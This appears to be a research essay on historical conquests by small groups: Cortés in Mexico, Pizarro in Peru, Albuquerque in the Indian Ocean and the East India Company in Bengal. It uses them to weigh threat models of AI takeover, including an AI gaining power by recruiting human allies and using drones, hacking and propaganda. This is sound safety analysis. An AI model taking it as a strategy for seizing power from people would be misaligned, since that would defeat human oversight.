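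The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, and Cortés gathered a coalition while smallpox spread through the country. For the final assault in May 1521, Kokotajlo gives about 1,000 Spaniards, 80,000 to 200,000 indigenous allies, 16 cannon and 13 boats, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors and 400 boats. These figures come from Wikipedia, and their wide ranges suggest they are rough. Even with the lowest figure for the allies, the Spaniards were little more than 1% of their own army. The number of Spaniards had doubled since the landing, while their whole army, allies included, had grown at least 160-fold. After the victory, the Spaniards broke their treaties with the allies and took control of the whole region.

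### Peru, 1532–1572

Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men. In *Arms and the Asian*, Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008) count 168 men and 67 horses, and Kokotajlo also gives 168 men. When Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532, an epidemic had killed the old emperor, and Atahualpa, one of the emperor's sons, had just defeated another in a civil war over the succession.

Pizarro got close to Atahualpa by promising that he came in peace. At their meeting the Spaniards opened fire on the emperor's retinue and seized him. For months Pizarro gave orders to the Incas through his prisoner. He then killed Atahualpa, allied with some of the Inca generals and marched on the capital, Cuzco, which fell in 1533.

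Securing the rest took much longer. The Spaniards governed through puppet emperors, and one of them, Manco Inca, escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake Cuzco. The conquerors then fought a civil war among themselves. Kokotajlo dates complete Spanish dominance to 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

Conquest took even longer elsewhere. The historian Alistair Hennessy notes that the centralised Aztec and Inca empires fell quickly, while nomadic and jungle peoples remained unconquered for centuries. Lecture notes from the University of Warwick quote J. Elliott's description of the years from 1519 to 1540, when Spain established a presence over large areas and asserted a sovereignty that was "more effective in some regions than in others". The conquests' reputation for speed therefore rests on how quickly the two capitals fell.

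### The Indian Ocean, 1506–1515

Kokotajlo predicted that Cortés and Pizarro would not be isolated cases and went looking for a third. In a later talk, he said it took him about twenty minutes to find Afonso de Albuquerque, whom he had never heard of when he began writing. This was a fair test of his hunch, but a search for conquerors mostly turns up the ones who succeeded. He guessed that perhaps a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and starved. One reader suggested another success, Robert Clive's in Bengal in 1757.

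The Portuguese first sailed into the Indian Ocean in 1498, and from 1506 they planned to seize the strategic ports around it and shut everyone else out of the richest trade in the world. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. He also had a king's support and was governor of Portuguese India from 1509, so he is a weaker example of a small group acting alone.

| Place | Outcome |
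|---|---|
| Socotra, near the mouth of the Red Sea | Seizure in 1507, withdrawal in 1511 |
| Hormuz, at the entrance to the Persian Gulf | Seizure by 1508, withdrawal soon afterwards, secure control from 1515 |
| Goa, on India's west coast | Capture and loss early in 1510, recapture that November |
| Malacca, on the strait leading to China | Capture in 1511 |
| Aden, on the route into the Red Sea | Failed attack in 1513 |

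Without Aden, the Portuguese could not close the Red Sea, so Kokotajlo goes too far in writing that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, the campaign disrupted commerce but failed to halt it. Subrahmanyam and Parker write that the Muslim merchants of Kerala, in south-west India, kept trading with the Red Sea and southern Arabia despite every Portuguese attempt to stop them.

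The Portuguese had their clearest advantage at sea, though it shrank fast. In 1502 a squadron of eighteen ships met an Indian fleet of about ninety off the Malabar coast. The Portuguese sailed past in a line, firing heavy guns at the waterline and reloading with premeasured bags of powder, then turned and did it again. They sank several Indian ships and escaped almost unharmed.

Six years later, off Chaul, a fleet from Mamluk Egypt and its Indian allies defeated a Portuguese fleet. According to one account, a single large gun sank the Portuguese flagship. The Portuguese beat the same opponents off Diu in 1509, but Subrahmanyam and Parker attribute this victory mainly to the desertion of the Mamluks' allies. By 1513 Albuquerque was telling his king that the guns made in Goa were better than Germany's.

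### Weapons

Historians tend to give many causes for these conquests. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* cites the conquistadors' audacity, firepower and horses, as well as disease and divisions within the empires. Not all of these causes were present in all three cases.

| | Mexico | Peru | Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in weapons | Large | Large | Small on land, larger at sea for a few years |
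| Epidemic | After the emperor's capture, before the final assault | Before Pizarro's arrival | Not a factor |
| Internal conflict | Rival and resentful cities | Civil war | Rivalry between states |
| Captured ruler | Yes | Yes | No |
| Local allies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo thinks the Spanish advantage in weapons was real but modest. He notes that an arquebus, an early handgun, took about two minutes to reload, so the Spaniards mostly used swords. Many of them replaced their metal armour with Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. They were nearly annihilated several times. Kokotajlo also doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they would have known the country far better than the Spaniards did.

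Historians describe a wider gap. Subrahmanyam and Parker call the contest in Mexico and Peru deeply unequal because the Spaniards' enemies had never faced handguns or steel weapons. A reader sent Kokotajlo a military historian's judgement that American armies were thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia in military technology, and that a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the Atlantic. This suggests that the most important weapons were old ones. After more reading, Kokotajlo similarly ranked horses first, then steel armour and steel weapons, and then guns. He added that the small fleet the Spaniards built on the lake around Tenochtitlan may have been necessary for victory.

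He didn't see much conflict between this and his own view, though he conceded that the 500 local warriors might have managed it after all. But it makes the word "modest" harder to justify. In his 2019 essay he had guessed that a thirty-year lead in military technology would be enough to conquer the world. Mexico and Peru are weak evidence about leads of that size if the gap there was closer to three thousand years. The Portuguese in Asia are the better test of a small lead, and they took a string of ports while the inland empires survived. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are consistent with larger technological gaps allowing larger conquests.

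### Disease

The most serious objection to Kokotajlo's essay was that epidemics were responsible for the conquests of Mexico and Peru. Matthew Barnett argued this at length. Smallpox, measles and other European diseases eventually killed most of the people of the Americas, commanders as well as soldiers, and nobody understood what was happening. In Barnett's view, a society that has lost 90% of its people has more or less ceased to function. He also pointed to Africa, where people had immunity to European diseases and Europeans conquered little until the late nineteenth century.

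Kokotajlo had several replies.

- Albuquerque succeeded without any help from disease.
- In Mexico, smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, who made up nearly all of his army.
- Cortés had seized Moctezuma and ruled through him before smallpox arrived.
- Even a 90% loss changes less than it seems to. If a small force can conquer a region 10,000 times its size, the epidemic reduces this to 1,000 times, which is still remarkable.

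The arithmetic is right only if a society's power falls in proportion to its population, which Barnett denied. An army of 100,000 that loses half its men and all its generals has lost much more than half its strength. Kokotajlo answered that, as he remembered the figures, the Black Death had killed a comparable share of Europeans, yet small bands of adventurers had not taken over their governments. That is a good point, although he admitted he hadn't studied the period.

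Africa provides weak evidence for either view. Tropical diseases killed Europeans and their horses there, so we can't tell how a small force with better weapons would have done if both armies had been healthy.

Barnett and another reader persuaded Kokotajlo to limit his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the limit after reading the histories. One of them led him to estimate that without smallpox, Cortés would still have had a better than 10% chance of success, and possibly better than 50%.

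The timing of the epidemics supports Kokotajlo's argument more in Mexico than in Peru. Cortés captured Moctezuma without any help from smallpox, though it may have helped him greatly in the final siege. By the time Pizarro invaded Peru, an epidemic had killed the emperor and his chosen heir, which led to a civil war between the emperor's sons. Kokotajlo replies that civil wars are common anyway. This is true, but his claim then applies only to societies in the middle of one.

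### Allies and captured rulers

Local allies and some advantage in weapons are the only causes that appear in all three cases. Kokotajlo bases his general model of conquest on the allies. He argues that a takeover is mostly a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey. To each person, the conqueror has to look like the claimant everyone else will follow. The conqueror also has to beat rivals one at a time, with each victory bringing in allies for the next battle, who can include the enemies just beaten.

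One reader suggested that conquest is more like the spread of an infection than a contest of strength. Once a group is good enough at turning the people it defeats into supporters, its final size depends mainly on how many people there are to win over. That would explain why Kokotajlo found no sensible ratio between the conquistadors' advantages and the size of their conquests.

Mexico was a collection of mutually hostile peoples who were used to seeking outside help against whoever was strongest. The Tlaxcalans were already at war, and 600 foreigners with horses and cannon were useful allies. Helping the Spaniards earned Tlaxcala better treatment than its neighbours under Spanish rule. The Spaniards also left most local rulers in place at first and collected tribute through the existing system, so many people exchanged one distant overlord for another.

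This makes it puzzling that the Spaniards took control, since they were as divided as anyone. An ambitious Aztec or Inca lord might have used one Spanish faction against another, and Kokotajlo asks why none did so successfully. He thinks the answer is mostly factors he doesn't identify, but partly diplomatic cunning gained from experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean. Pizarro also consulted Cortés before setting out, whereas the Incas had never heard of the conquest of the Aztecs.

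Another likely reason is that the conquistadors had more support than their initial numbers suggested. Their claim to speak for a powerful king may have got them their audiences with both emperors. More men kept arriving from overseas after the first victories. A local lord who destroyed one expedition would have had to deal with the next.

Seizing the ruler worked because both empires were centralised. With one ambush, Pizarro gained an army's obedience. But the advantage didn't last. According to Macmillan, Moctezuma lost influence once Cortés held him, and within months his people were attacking the palace. The Maya, who had no single ruler to kidnap, were much harder to conquer. Little evidence supports the popular explanation that the Aztecs took Cortés for a god. The claim comes from sources written after the conquest, and historians can't verify it.

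### The military revolution and its critics

The conquerors in Kokotajlo's cases all came from Iberia within about thirty years, and historians have a well-known theory about what Europeans of that period had in common, the "military revolution" thesis. As Kinkel's (2019) review of *Empires of the Weak* summarises it, guns and new kinds of fortresses forced European rulers between 1450 and 1750 to raise larger and better-trained armies, which required larger bureaucracies to manage them.

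Geoffrey Parker, the historian most closely associated with applying the thesis to overseas conquest, and his co-author Subrahmanyam break it into four developments:

- From about 1430, heavy bronze cannon could knock down tall medieval walls.
- About a century later, low geometric fortresses gave the advantage back to defenders.
- In the early sixteenth century, shipbuilders learned to arm large sailing ships with heavy guns.
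- After 1590, infantry fired in volleys, with one rank shooting while the others reloaded.

On this view, constant war at home gave Europeans a military and naval advantage that made expansion abroad possible and profitable. Subrahmanyam and Parker argue that even a slight advantage was decisive against technologically isolated societies. Kokotajlo makes a similar claim.

Subrahmanyam and Parker concede that the military revolution explains little about the conquests of Mexico and Peru. The Spaniards there fought few sieges and even fewer naval battles, and both Cortés and Pizarro died long before volley fire came into use. The Portuguese in India liked to point out that they faced people who already had guns and steel swords. Subrahmanyam and Parker remark that a force the size of Pizarro's could not have destroyed the Mughal Empire. European gunners also sold their skills to Indian rulers,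 and perhaps 5,000 such renegades were in the region by 1600. In 1632 the Mughals besieged the Portuguese at Hughli and won. Of the revolution's four developments, only the geometric fortress helped Europeans wherever they went.

J. C. Sharman, who studies international relations, rejects the military revolution thesis altogether. In *Myths of military revolution* he argues that the features that defined the revolution in Europe were missing from European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas. The forces in Mexico and Goa were small expeditions, not mass armies of drilled musketeers. He concludes that before industrialisation, Europeans expanded by winning local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful states. For example, a trader who wanted a warehouse in a strong Asian empire asked permission and paid for it. According to the bookseller Boffins Books' description of his book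 *Empires of the Weak*, disease in the Americas and supremacy at sea also helped Europeans expand, but they had no general military superiority.

Other historians think Sharman goes too far. One reviewer accepted that Asian powers were generally a match for Europeans on land, but objected that Sharman treats technology and institutions as if they had to explain everything or nothing. The reviewer pointed to European banks, public debt and joint-stock companies, which pooled many investors' capital, and to the naval superiority that helped the British defeat Mysore, in southern India, at the end of the eighteenth century. The reviewer also doubted that the early conquests were as insignificant as Sharman suggests, because plundered American silver and gold paid for much of Europe's trade with Asia.

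*Beyond Guns, Germs, and Steel* takes a position between the two. It argues that technology gave European mariners an advantage in Asian waters, but that Asian powers could overcome it, as Oman's Ya'rubi dynasty and the Zheng family's maritime empire in China did.

For Kokotajlo's cases, the naval evidence seems to favour this middle position. The battle of 1502 is hard to explain without better ships and guns, and Chaul shows how quickly opponents could respond. Albuquerque was hardly deferential, since he attacked first, but his targets were city-states and the outlying ports of larger kingdoms, and he never tried to march on a major Asian capital.

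### How far this is from a decisive strategic advantage

Small outside groups did seize power rapidly, and they did not begin with more power than everyone else. This refutes the view that Kokotajlo was answering. A takeover may need much less than the combined strength of its opponents if they won't unite.

It doesn't follow that Cortés had a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). He couldn't dominate even Mexico, let alone the world, until local allies supplied him with armies. Anyone with a DSA would win even against a united opposition, but if the Aztecs and Tlaxcalans had joined forces in 1519, 600 Spaniards with a few cannon would almost certainly have lost. Bostrom's definition does cover "other advantages" besides technology, and a talent for recruiting allies could count as one, but its success depends on what the potential allies decide.

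These conquests were also smaller in scale than a global AI takeover would be. Spain and Portugal together never came close to ruling the world, and a few hundred men could not have conquered the Ottoman, Mughal or Ming empires.

Kokotajlo's argument doesn't depend on the conquistadors having had a DSA, because he wants to show that a takeover might be possible without one. His AI version requires no new physical technology. Better software for piloting drones, breaking into computers and spreading propaganda might be enough, if people with armies chose to use it against one another. This differs from the danger of an AI that disables every army in one night, because each stage depends on humans who could still refuse.

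The Tlaxcalans were in that position in the summer of 1520, when Cortés reached their city after fleeing Tenochtitlan. His army had been beaten and many of his men were dead. The Tlaxcalans could have destroyed the rest of the army, but they gave it shelter.

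## The East India Company in Bengal: from trade to taxation

Unlike Cortés, who had to find allies within months or die, the English East India Company could wait. It traded in Asia for a century and a half before it governed any large territory, and it is the closest historical case of a business that gathered money and positions until it ruled. But the pace was very uneven, and the Company took only eight years, from 1757 to 1765, to go from buying goods in Bengal, one of India's richest provinces, to collecting its taxes.

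### A tenant with a fort

The Company was a joint-stock venture formed by a group of London merchants. Its charter, which Elizabeth I granted on the last day of 1600, gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia but no rights that an Indian ruler had to respect. The merchants asked officials of the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India, for permission to open warehouses, and made their money by selling Indian cloth and other Asian goods in Europe. According to *Measuring Colonial Extraction* (Nogues-Marco, 2021), the Company paid for its Indian purchases with bullion until 1757. This gave rulers who wanted silver a good reason to let the Company stay.

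The Mughals had little to fear from the East India Company on land. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy (2025, *Origins of Colonialism*) describes a stand-off in which the Mughals were strong on land and weak at sea, while the European companies were the reverse. A quarrel with the emperor Aurangzeb from 1686 to 1690 nearly ended the Company's business in India. Even in the mid-eighteenth century, the Company was recruiting infantry in Madras from its doorkeepers and watchmen.

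After making peace with Aurangzeb, the Company settled at Calcutta in 1690. It built Fort William there and bought the right to collect rent from three villages, so it was already collecting taxes on a very small scale. In 1717 a later emperor let it trade in Bengal free of customs duties in return for a small fixed payment. This was its most valuable privilege, and its employees abused it by using the Company's passes for their private trade.

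Weavers and brokers depended on the Company's orders, and merchants increasingly relied on its fortified settlements for protection. In the 1740s the Marathas, a confederacy from western India, repeatedly raided Bengal. Open Magazine's *The Birth of Modern India*, a favourable review of Roy's economic history of the period, describes how merchants fled raids and regional wars and took their capital to the Company's ports.

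Bengal's rulers, the nawabs, could see all of this. In theory they governed for the Mughal emperor, but by then they were largely independent. The nawab Murshid Quli Khan stopped the Company from buying more villages, even though the emperor had approved the purchases. When his successors needed money, they demanded it from the European companies. They treated the Company as troublesome but profitable, which was accurate at the time.

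### Eight years

Siraj ud-Daula, who became nawab in 1756, took the fort more seriously. The Company was strengthening it for a war with France, and he ordered the work to stop. When it continued, he marched on Calcutta and captured the city in June. A ruler of Bengal could still throw the Company out, but he couldn't stop it from coming back. Robert Clive recaptured Calcutta in January 1757 with Company soldiers from Madras and the help of British warships.

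Siraj had also fallen out with Bengal's leading bankers. The historian William Dalrymple writes in *Seths Underwrote The Company Raj* (Outlook India) that Clive was preparing to take his troops back to Madras in March when the bankers' envoys invited him to join a coup.

In June, about 3,000 men on the Company's side faced the nawab's army of some 50,000 at Plassey, according to figures from earlier accounts collected in *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (Roy, 2010). Roy quotes an Indian historian who called Plassey "a transaction, not a battle". Much of the nawab's army hardly fought, because Mir Jafar, one of its commanders, had agreed to replace the nawab.

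Mir Jafar became nawab, and in return the Company got compensation and land rights near Calcutta, while Clive and other officers took large presents. In *The Permanent Settlement and the Emergence of a British State*, Roy (2023) calls the Company of these years "more a kingmaker than the king". Bengal still had its own ruler, army and tax officials, but the ruler now relied on the Company's soldiers and owed it more than he could easily raise.

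In 1760 the Company replaced Mir Jafar with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who gave it the revenues of three more districts. Mir Qasim saw the Company as a danger, so he moved his capital further from Calcutta, trained an army on European lines and tried to collect more tax from Bengal's landlords. When English traders refused to pay internal duties, he abolished the duties for everyone so that Indian merchants could compete with them. The Company went to war with him in 1763 and drove him into neighbouring Awadh.

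He came back with the ruler of Awadh and the Mughal emperor as allies, and in October 1764 the Company defeated them at Buxar. Open Magazine reports that Roy attributes such victories to the Company's single chain of command. Its opponents fielded much larger armies, but each division answered to a separate warlord and information passed slowly between divisions, so a small setback at the front could start a panic at the rear.

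In August 1765 the emperor granted the Company the diwani, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Company promised him a yearly tribute and paid the nawab an allowance. The nawab kept much of the civil administration for several years, but he could no longer pay for an army that might challenge the Company. If Bengal had a point of no return, it probably came between the recapture of Calcutta and Buxar. Siraj could expel the Company on his own in 1756, but Mir Qasim could not do so in 1764, even with the emperor's help.

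### Taxes, credit, soldiers and land

The diwani turned the Company into a fiscal-military state, meaning one that raises taxes and loans on a large scale to pay for war. From then on, its growth fed itself:

1. Land taxes paid for sepoys, Indian soldiers whom Europeans trained and commanded.
2. Regular tax income reassured lenders, who advanced cash when the Company needed it quickly.
3. The larger army conquered a neighbour, or made him pay for protection.
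4. The new taxes or payments supported more loans and more sepoys.

Awadh went through the third step slowly. After Buxar it kept its ruler but relied on the Company for defence. Roy estimates that it spent about 74% of its revenue on payments for that defence in the late 1780s and early 1790s. This left its ruler little money for his own army, which made him even more dependent on the Company. In 1801 he handed over Rohilkhand, one of his most fertile regions.

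Nogues-Marco reconstructed the Company's Indian budgets from the accounts it prepared for Parliament. They begin in 1787–88, so they do not cover the first two decades after the diwani, and they leave out corruption, which went unrecorded. The amounts below are in millions of pounds.

| Year | Gross revenue | Military spending | Military share of expenses | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1787–88 | 7.1 | 3.1 | 74% | 1.3 |
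| 1792–93 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 76% | 2.2 |
| 1797–98 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 77% | 0.6 |
| 1802–03 | 13.8 | 6.6 | 73% | 2.4 |
| 1807–08 | 16.0 | 7.6 | 70% | 2.0 |
| 1812–13 | 16.7 | 7.2 | 69% | 2.8 |
| 1817–18 | 18.3 | 9.3 | 77% | 2.5 |

The surplus is what remained after the Company also paid tax collection costs and allowances to local rulers, which together took about a fifth of gross revenue. Land tax made up 71% to 78% of gross revenue in these years.

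The largest jump in revenue, of about two-thirds, came between 1797–98 and 1802–03, when the Company conquered Mysore and took over the land from Awadh. Military spending had already risen by a third in the previous five years, while revenue had fallen slightly, so the Company was paying for the army before it got the land.

Roy puts the Company's standing army at 153,000 men in 1808, about fifty times the force it had at Plassey. Dalrymple gives a similar figure and says the army had grown from 115,000 within a few years of 1798.

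The Company borrowed to pay its soldiers until it could collect new taxes. According to Roy, its debt rose from 120% of its annual revenue in 1793 to over 300% in 1809, and it raised 90% of its war finance in India. Since revenue roughly doubled in that time, the debt must have grown four- or fivefold. Losing a major war could easily have bankrupted the Company. A Dutch visitor to Calcutta, writing before most of the conquests, thought that if the English ever lost their power there, the likely reason would be the cost of their army.

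Nogues-Marco attributes much of the debt to trade rather than war. In every year in the table, tax revenue exceeded spending on the army and everything else. She argues that the Company used the surpluses, and much of what it borrowed, to buy goods for London. After 1757 it virtually stopped sending bullion and used Bengal's taxes to pay for the province's exports. She adopts an estimate of £30.2 million for the commercial debt accumulated by 1815, and treats the rest as the government's debt.

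The two kinds of debt are hard to separate, because the same organisation bought both cloth and weapons. The politician Thomas Macaulay told Parliament in 1833 that the difficulty of dividing the Company's debts between its two roles was political, not arithmetical. But what any particular loan paid for makes little difference to the loop, since a loan that bought cloth left more tax money for soldiers. The table also covers only seven years, and some of the years between them were probably worse.

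The Company also took more from the land it already held. Roy says that Bengal's revenue rose from about £2 million in the nawabs' last days to over £5 million twenty-five years after the takeover, and that the entire increase came from landlords rather than better harvests. Nogues-Marco cites a much smaller figure from the historian Peter Marshall, who found that land revenue in Bengal and Orissa was only 20% higher in the early 1790s than in 1757. Marshall's figure allows for inflation and covers land tax alone, which explains some of the difference, but perhaps not all. Even a 20% increase was a heavy burden, because a famine in 1769–70 had killed about 30% of a population of ten million.

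### Why the rivals' taxes did not become armies

Indian states also spent most of their money on war. Around 1780 the Peshwa, who led the Marathas, spent about 80% of his revenue on his army and forts. But war made his treasury poorer. Roy reports that the Peshwa's revenue fell from £4 million in 1765 to £2.1 million in 1813, and then to £1.6 million before the British took over. Lost territory accounted for only part of this fall.

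The rest came from how he paid for soldiers. Suppose a ruler needs 5,000 horsemen and has no cash. He can grant a commander a district's taxes in exchange for the men. The ruler gets his army but loses those taxes, so he has even less cash for the next war and has to grant another district. After enough wars, the commanders hold most of the revenue and can decide for themselves whether to fight. In Roy's account, the Company was the only power in eighteenth-century India that kept raising its revenue while it fought.

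The Company managed this by changing what happened to a landlord who didn't pay his taxes. Under the nawabs, an official might arrive with armed men, but he rarely took the land. The Company was slow to find a better method. It sent out supervisors in 1769 to value estates, and auctioned tax-collection rights to outsiders with money. Roy describes these inquiries as a mess in which paid officers created more problems than they solved.

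The Company finally adopted the Permanent Settlement in 1793. Each landlord received a deed of ownership that the courts would enforce, and he could sell or mortgage the land. In return, he owed a tax that the Company fixed permanently, at a level most landlords could not easily pay. If he fell behind, the Company sold the estate to the highest bidder. Many large estates broke up, and bankers and officials bought the pieces. Within a few years, the Company had used courts and auctions to remove the old military families, who might have led a rebellion, from the landlord class.

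The Company also had a different relationship with its soldiers. Haidar Ali, the ruler of Mysore, paid his cavalry fixed wages, but when money was short he cut their days of service and expected them to make up the difference by plunder. Irregular horsemen owned their mounts and got no compensation for losing them, so they had good reason to avoid a hard fight. The Company recruited peasants, mostly men with no position in another ruler's army, and by the early nineteenth century it was giving pensions or land to those who served long enough.

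Geography helped the Company. In 1795 Bengal yielded about £52 of revenue per square mile, compared with about £14 for Mysore in 1799. A ruler of dry, thinly populated country had to send more officials over longer distances to collect the same sum. Haidar Ali's son, Tipu Sultan, tried to centralise Mysore's taxes much as the Company did, but he had to work through hereditary village officers whom he could neither trust nor remove. Roy adds that the Company's coastal bases had safer food supplies and attracted skilled workers and capital, which helped it recover quickly from defeats.

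But the nawabs had governed the same rich land and never became the strongest power in India, so Roy thinks that institutions mattered as well as geography. His argument is convincing for the decades after 1793, but it can't explain how the Company got Bengal. The land market came nearly thirty years after that, and Roy himself says that in the middle of the century the Company was competing for power in much the same way as its rivals.

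### What the bankers wanted

Soldiers expect regular pay, but land taxes arrive after the harvest, and often hundreds of miles from the army. Indian bankers solved both problems for the Company by lending it cash and handling bills of exchange, which let it deposit money in one city and withdraw it in another. Some bankers sent agents to travel with the troops.

The Company's relationship with the Jagat Seths, a family whose title means "bankers of the world", began long before the conquest. The family controlled Bengal's coinage and the transfer of its taxes, and according to Dalrymple, it lent the Company an average of 400,000 rupees a year between 1718 and 1730. In 1756 Siraj ud-Daula ordered the head of the family, Mahtab Rai, to provide 30 million rupees, and struck him when he said it was impossible. The family then raised the money to bribe Clive. The French commander in Bengal thought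 the English could never have carried out the coup against Siraj without the family's help.

The Jagat Seths helped start the Company's takeover of Bengal but could not control how it developed. They presumably expected a nawab who would leave their wealth alone and let them keep handling the province's money, but this arrangement lasted only a few years. Mir Qasim had Mahtab Rai and his cousin killed in 1763, and in 1782 the Company made the rival house of Gopaldas government banker.

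Later bankers were dealing with a government and, like most lenders to governments, wanted to be sure of repayment. Dalrymple quotes the historian Rajat Kanta Ray, who thought the Company's advantages were its reputation for paying its debts and the largest revenue surplus in India, which it could offer as security. Around 1800 Bengal produced a surplus of 25 million rupees a year, while Scindia, one of the main Maratha rulers, got 1.2 million from his home territory. Bankers also expected the Company to protect them and leave their wealth alone, and two firms in Benares asked for preference in supplying its army with cash.

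Roy doubts that the bankers explain the outcome. Indian rulers depended on private finance just as heavily, and lenders prefer states that already look solvent, so the Company's strong revenue may have attracted the loans. This seems right for the wars after 1798, since the Company already had Bengal's taxes to offer. It is less persuasive for 1757, when the Company had no province to tax and the bankers were choosing between a nawab who hit them and a foreign army that could remove him.

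The Company borrowed from Europeans as well as Indian firms. Nogues-Marco cites an estimate that in 1836 Europeans living in India held 74% of its registered debt, and many of them were its employees. The Indian share may have been larger during the wars, and the figure doesn't measure the short-term cash that kept an army moving. But employees who lent to the Company had a stake, beyond their salaries, in its survival as a government.

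### Plunder or a better offer

Dalrymple and Roy agree that wealthy Indians helped the Company, but disagree about what kind of event the takeover was. Dalrymple, who wrote *The Anarchy*, sees it as corporate violence and plunder by "a dangerously unregulated private company" that existed to enrich its investors. He also stresses the Company's hold on British politics. Men who had made fortunes in India bought seats in Parliament, and Parliament supplied the Company with ships and soldiers.

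Roy considers this account dramatic but poor history. In the passages that Open Magazine quotes, he argues that allies ceded more land to the Company than it conquered from enemies, and that many Indians preferred it because they didn't trust one another. Merchants had reason to fear the alternatives. People in western Bengal remembered rape and pillage by Maratha raiders, and rulers who needed money for war sometimes ruined the merchants they took it from. The Company offered courts, safer ports and lower taxes on trade. Bankers in Benares openly supported it on many occasions.

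Roy's evidence about merchants is strong, but they were a small part of the population, and nobody consulted the peasants who paid the land tax. His claim also fits bankers better than the inland traders of Bengal in the early 1760s, who had to compete with Englishmen who paid no duties. An alliance with the Company could be a choice between bad options, some of which the Company had created. Roy himself says the English had helped cause Awadh's financial crisis, which they later gave as a reason for taking over Awadh.

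They also disagree about the results. According to Open Magazine, Roy judges that the Company's rise made almost no difference to the average Indian, and that India was already poor. Nogues-Marco agrees that Mughal land taxes were also high, but says that Mughal rulers eased their demands in bad years while the Company collected regardless of the harvest. By several of the estimates she reviews, the Company's land tax took about half of what the land produced. There is too little evidence on living standards to settle the disagreement.

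The two accounts of how the Company came to rule are more compatible than either suggests. The Company used force against rulers and offered security to people with capital, and each made the other more effective. The army's victories gave bankers good reason to finance it, and their money enabled it to win more often.

### Whether trade caused the seizure

The Company did not gain control of Bengal through trade. If it had, its power should have grown with its business, making it steadily harder for the nawabs to remove. Instead, it had little power on land for a century and a half, and Siraj captured its headquarters within months of taking office. Bengal also didn't depend much on the Company. Open Magazine reports Roy's calculation that textiles, the only important product Bengal traded, made up 2% of the province's income in 1763. The Dutch and the French had trading posts in Bengal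 too, but neither came to govern it.

The Company had no settled plan of conquest. Roy notes that some directors thought colonies wasteful, because the Company's purpose was to earn money for shareholders. He also cites Marshall's finding that mainstream British politicians condemned territorial expansion for at least thirty years after Plassey. But Roy also cites Philip Stern, who has shown that the Company claimed a right to govern territory overseas almost from its start, long before it had the means to do so.

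The changes of the 1740s and 1750s were mostly outside the Company's trade. Mughal authority had weakened, and war with France brought more troops to India. European infantry methods also gave small forces a temporary advantage. Dalrymple dates the start of this advantage to 1746, when 700 French-trained sepoys beat more than 10,000 horsemen near Madras, and says that Indian states began to catch up by the mid-1760s. The Company took Bengal between those dates. In 1780 Mysore destroyed a Company division of 3,800 men, but by then the Company could afford to replace it.

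Trade was far from sufficient for the seizure, but it was close to necessary because it put the Company in a position to use the opening. The Company had a fortified port, ships and a forty-year relationship with the bankers who planned the coup. It also had a quarrel to pursue, because its employees wanted to keep their duty-free trade. An army that had arrived in 1757 without any of this would probably not have been invited or known whom to bribe.

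After the seizure, the Company accumulated the power that made it irremovable. It gained Bengal's taxes eight years later and became the dominant power in India fifty-three years after that, in 1818, when it defeated the Peshwa and annexed his territory. No Indian rival of the same size remained.

### London steps in

Only the British Parliament still had authority over the Company, and it moved slowly. It began to intervene in 1767, at first largely to get a share of the Company's money. In 1772, after the famine in Bengal, with high military costs and generous dividends to pay, the Company ran short of cash and asked the government for help.

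Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act of 1773, sixteen years after Plassey and eight after the diwani. The Act created a governor-general and council in Bengal and a royal court in Calcutta, and made the directors show ministers their correspondence about government and revenue. According to Nogues-Marco, the Act and an accompanying one also capped dividends and directed the Company to use its profits and taxes to reduce its debts. But the governor-general had only one vote on a council that could overrule him, and he had little power over the Company's other Indian territories.

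The India Act of 1784 went further by setting up a government board to supervise the Company's rule in India and requiring yearly accounts of its trade, taxes and debts. It also declared that schemes of conquest were against the wish and honour of the nation, but the Company conquered most of its remaining rivals over the next thirty-five years.

Distance was one reason. A letter from London took months to reach Calcutta, so a governor-general could begin a war and explain it afterwards. Lord Wellesley, who held the post from 1798, did this repeatedly. He lost the job in 1805 after the cost alarmed officials in London, but the Company kept most of the territory he had taken.

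Parliament's spending rules also favoured the army. As Nogues-Marco explains, the charters of 1793 and 1813 required the Company to spend its Indian taxes, after the cost of collecting them, first on the army and navy and second on interest to creditors in India. Officials in London could now see the accounts and replace a reckless governor, but they did not want to give up the revenue.

None of these laws gave Bengal's taxes back to a government in Bengal. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and all of its trading in 1833, after which its only role was to govern. The Crown took over in 1858, after a great rebellion. Indian taxpayers went on funding the shareholders' dividends until the 1870s.

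## Whether capital or capability built the empires, and what carries over to AI

The East India Company conquered most of India with borrowed money and soldiers on regular pay, which suggests that capital builds empires. Pizarro's capture of the Inca emperor with 168 men suggests that superior weapons and tactics do. The slow route to an AI takeover has the better precedent if capital mattered most, and the fast route does if capability mattered most. Historians have developed both explanations in detail, but each fits only part of the record.

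### The case for capital

The historian Brewer's *The Sinews of Power* made "fiscal-military state" the standard term for Britain between 1688 and 1783. He argued that Britain could not have fought its wars or expanded its empire without much higher taxes, heavy borrowing and a large administration to manage both. The title alludes to an idea that the University of Oxford's *The British Fiscal-Military State During the American War of Independence* traces to Cicero, who called a limitless supply of money the sinews of war.

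The usual starting point is 1694, when the new Bank of England lent the government £1.2 million at 8% (Bank of England 2020). The Bank's account of its founding adds that goldsmiths had been charging the government more than twice that rate, and that 1,268 people put up the money in eleven days. Over the next 120 years the government's debt grew enormously, while the yearly charge per pound of debt fell. The amounts below come from O'Reilly's *National Debt*, and the last column divides the yearly charge by the debt.

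| Year | Debt (£ million) | Yearly charge (£ million) | Charge as a share of debt |
|---|---|---|---|
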